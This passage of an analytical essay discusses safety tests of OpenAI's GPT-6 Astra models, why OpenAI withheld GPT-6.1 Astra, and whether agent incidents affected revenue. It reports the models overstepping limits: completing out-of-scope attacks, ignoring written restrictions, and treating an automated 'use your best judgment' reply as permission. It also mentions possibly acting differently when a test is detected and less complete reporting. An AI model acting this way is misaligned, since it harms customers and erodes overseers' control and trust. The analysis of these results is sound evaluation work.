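| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
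|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond permitted targets on difficult or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for serious violations in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: completed an attack outside the test's scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results can all be correct. GPT-6 Astra may overstep less often in general but more often when it has a chance to carry out an elaborate attack. It is also more skilled, and AISI's percentages wouldn't count a weaker model's failed attempt at the same attack. But AISI found that attack activity overall was more frequent, so skill may not be the only reason for the higher percentages.

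The 29.2% figure is not the chance that a customer's agent will attack somebody, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, and few customers ask an agent to do security testing. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could have made it more reckless, since a simulated attack hurts nobody, or more careful, since a simulation suggests that somebody is checking its behavior.

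The test shows that GPT-6 Astra doesn't always respect a written limit. AISI changed the instructions to restrict the model to a list of local systems, and it still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. A customer who writes a similar limit is therefore depending partly on OpenAI's safeguards, but a classifier that looks for cyberattacks might not detect an agent opening the wrong payroll file.

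Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked permission before attacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Many buyers would want a model to ask. AISI had set up an automatic reply that told the model to use its best judgment. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Real customers could easily create the same situation. A programmer may tell an agent in advance to use its judgment while it runs overnight, or may approve its requests out of habit without reading them. A person who read the request and said no might have prevented the attack, so how much the model's questions protect customers depends on how they answer.

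OpenAI's count of violations is closer to ordinary use than AISI's test, so it allows a rough estimate of what violations might cost. At 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra would cause about six serious violations per 10,000 tasks. In the earlier invoice example, the firm saved an extra $40 a batch by dismissing the clerk. Assuming the clerk would have caught every violation, the firm would still save money as long as a violation cost it less than about $64,000 on average. Many firms would accept that risk for paying invoices but not for managing patients' records. The real rate could be quite different, because OpenAI chose the simulated tasks and customers will bring their own.

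### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI said it withheld the model because it had failed its safety tests, and this is the best-supported explanation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already acted on safety concerns in August, when it paused internal work on the original Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused other model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down.

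OpenAI's three decisions about Astra also fit a rule against releasing a model that behaves clearly worse than the one before it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company released it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than its predecessor, and released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about the same as GPT-6 Astra overall. But OpenAI hasn't presented this as its rule, and it accepted less complete reporting in GPT-6.2 Astra.

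A safety policy can reflect what customers want. Jain said OpenAI's bar is particularly high when it releases models to users, and the faults she described would affect those users directly. OpenAI and Anthropic are also competing for business customers, who can't easily use an agent whose reports they have to check.

OpenAI's treatment of cybersecurity somewhat supports this explanation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that in early November OpenAI let only vetted security teams use its most capable cybersecurity model, but two weeks later put models with comparable abilities on general sale. Misuse of those abilities would mostly hurt people other than the buyer. For example, a bank that never buys GPT-6.2 now has to assume that attackers have it. OpenAI was willing to sell this risky capability, with safeguards, soon after refusing to sell an agent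 that overstepped its own user's limits. However, it had delayed and restricted the original Astra because of the danger to others, so concern for customers can't fully explain its decisions.

Finding out whether OpenAI's own engineers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra could help separate the two motives. If they did, the company presumably thought experts could manage the model but worried about selling it. If OpenAI also withdrew the model internally, customers' reactions were probably less important to the decision.

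The evidence that liability motivated the decision is weaker. OpenAI would have found it hard to call an unauthorized action unforeseeable after recording the same behavior in its own tests, and California law no longer lets a developer blame the AI. But that law was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Jain did not mention lawsuits in any published remarks.

In June, OpenAI agreed to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the Trump administration asked it to, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about the request. But the company cited its own tests as the reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials were paying attention by September, particularly in Australia, but that isn't evidence that any of them asked OpenAI to withhold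 the model.

A company preparing to sell shares to the public might also want to avoid a scandal. In August, Axios described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for share sales. But in June Altman was already leaning toward a 2027 sale, so investors in a public offering weren't an immediate concern in September. Canceling a major product just before a developer conference could also alarm investors. Bloomberg reports that by mid-November OpenAI was raising private money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, which gave it a reason to look both careful and fast-growing.

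### Revenue during the incidents

Press reports put OpenAI's annual revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September. In between, the public learned much more about what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The rise in reported revenue doesn't necessarily mean that buyers don't care whether a developer can control its models.

The figures are too rough to support this. Nobody has audited them, and the September figure came from unnamed sources. Both are projections from recent sales, so $70 billion a year means OpenAI was taking in about $5.8 billion a month. The August report used a revenue run rate and the September report used annual recurring revenue, and the two measures may not count the same sales.

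Even accurate figures wouldn't show how much OpenAI would have earned without the incidents. If the incidents had reduced its annual revenue by 5%, from $74 billion to about $70 billion, the figures would show only the $70 billion. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and strong demand for a new model could hide the departure of worried customers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to businesses, the customers with the most to lose from an unreliable agent.

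Customers may also have thought the incidents had little bearing on the product they were buying, since the agents involved weren't the ones they used. Those who wanted to leave OpenAI had no obviously safer supplier to switch to. Anthropic had a similar problem. Help Net Security notes that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during the company's own tests.

The September figure doesn't show how buyers would have treated GPT-6.1 Astra, because they could never buy it. It also came too early to show whether they approved of OpenAI's decision. Any reward from customers for withholding the model would have appeared in October or later, mixed with the effects of several other releases.

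Individual customers' decisions would be better evidence than total revenue. For example, a bank might have kept its agents on an older model, moved some work to a competitor, or demanded a contract under which OpenAI pays for unauthorized actions. Microsoft offered GPT-6.2 Astra in its office software and coding tools within about a week of the launch, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and resells its models, so it isn't a typical customer.

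It can also be hard to tell why a buyer switched models. Webtekno reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on a test of coding quality at about a fifth of the cost. A software company that moved its agents from Astra to Sol in November might have been worried about Astra's behavior, or it might just have wanted to save money.

A cautious customer might not switch. The bookkeeper's firm could keep paying for Astra but remove the agent's access to shared passwords and have someone check its reports against its logs. OpenAI's revenue from the firm would stay the same, even though the firm had responded to the incidents by spending its own money on control.
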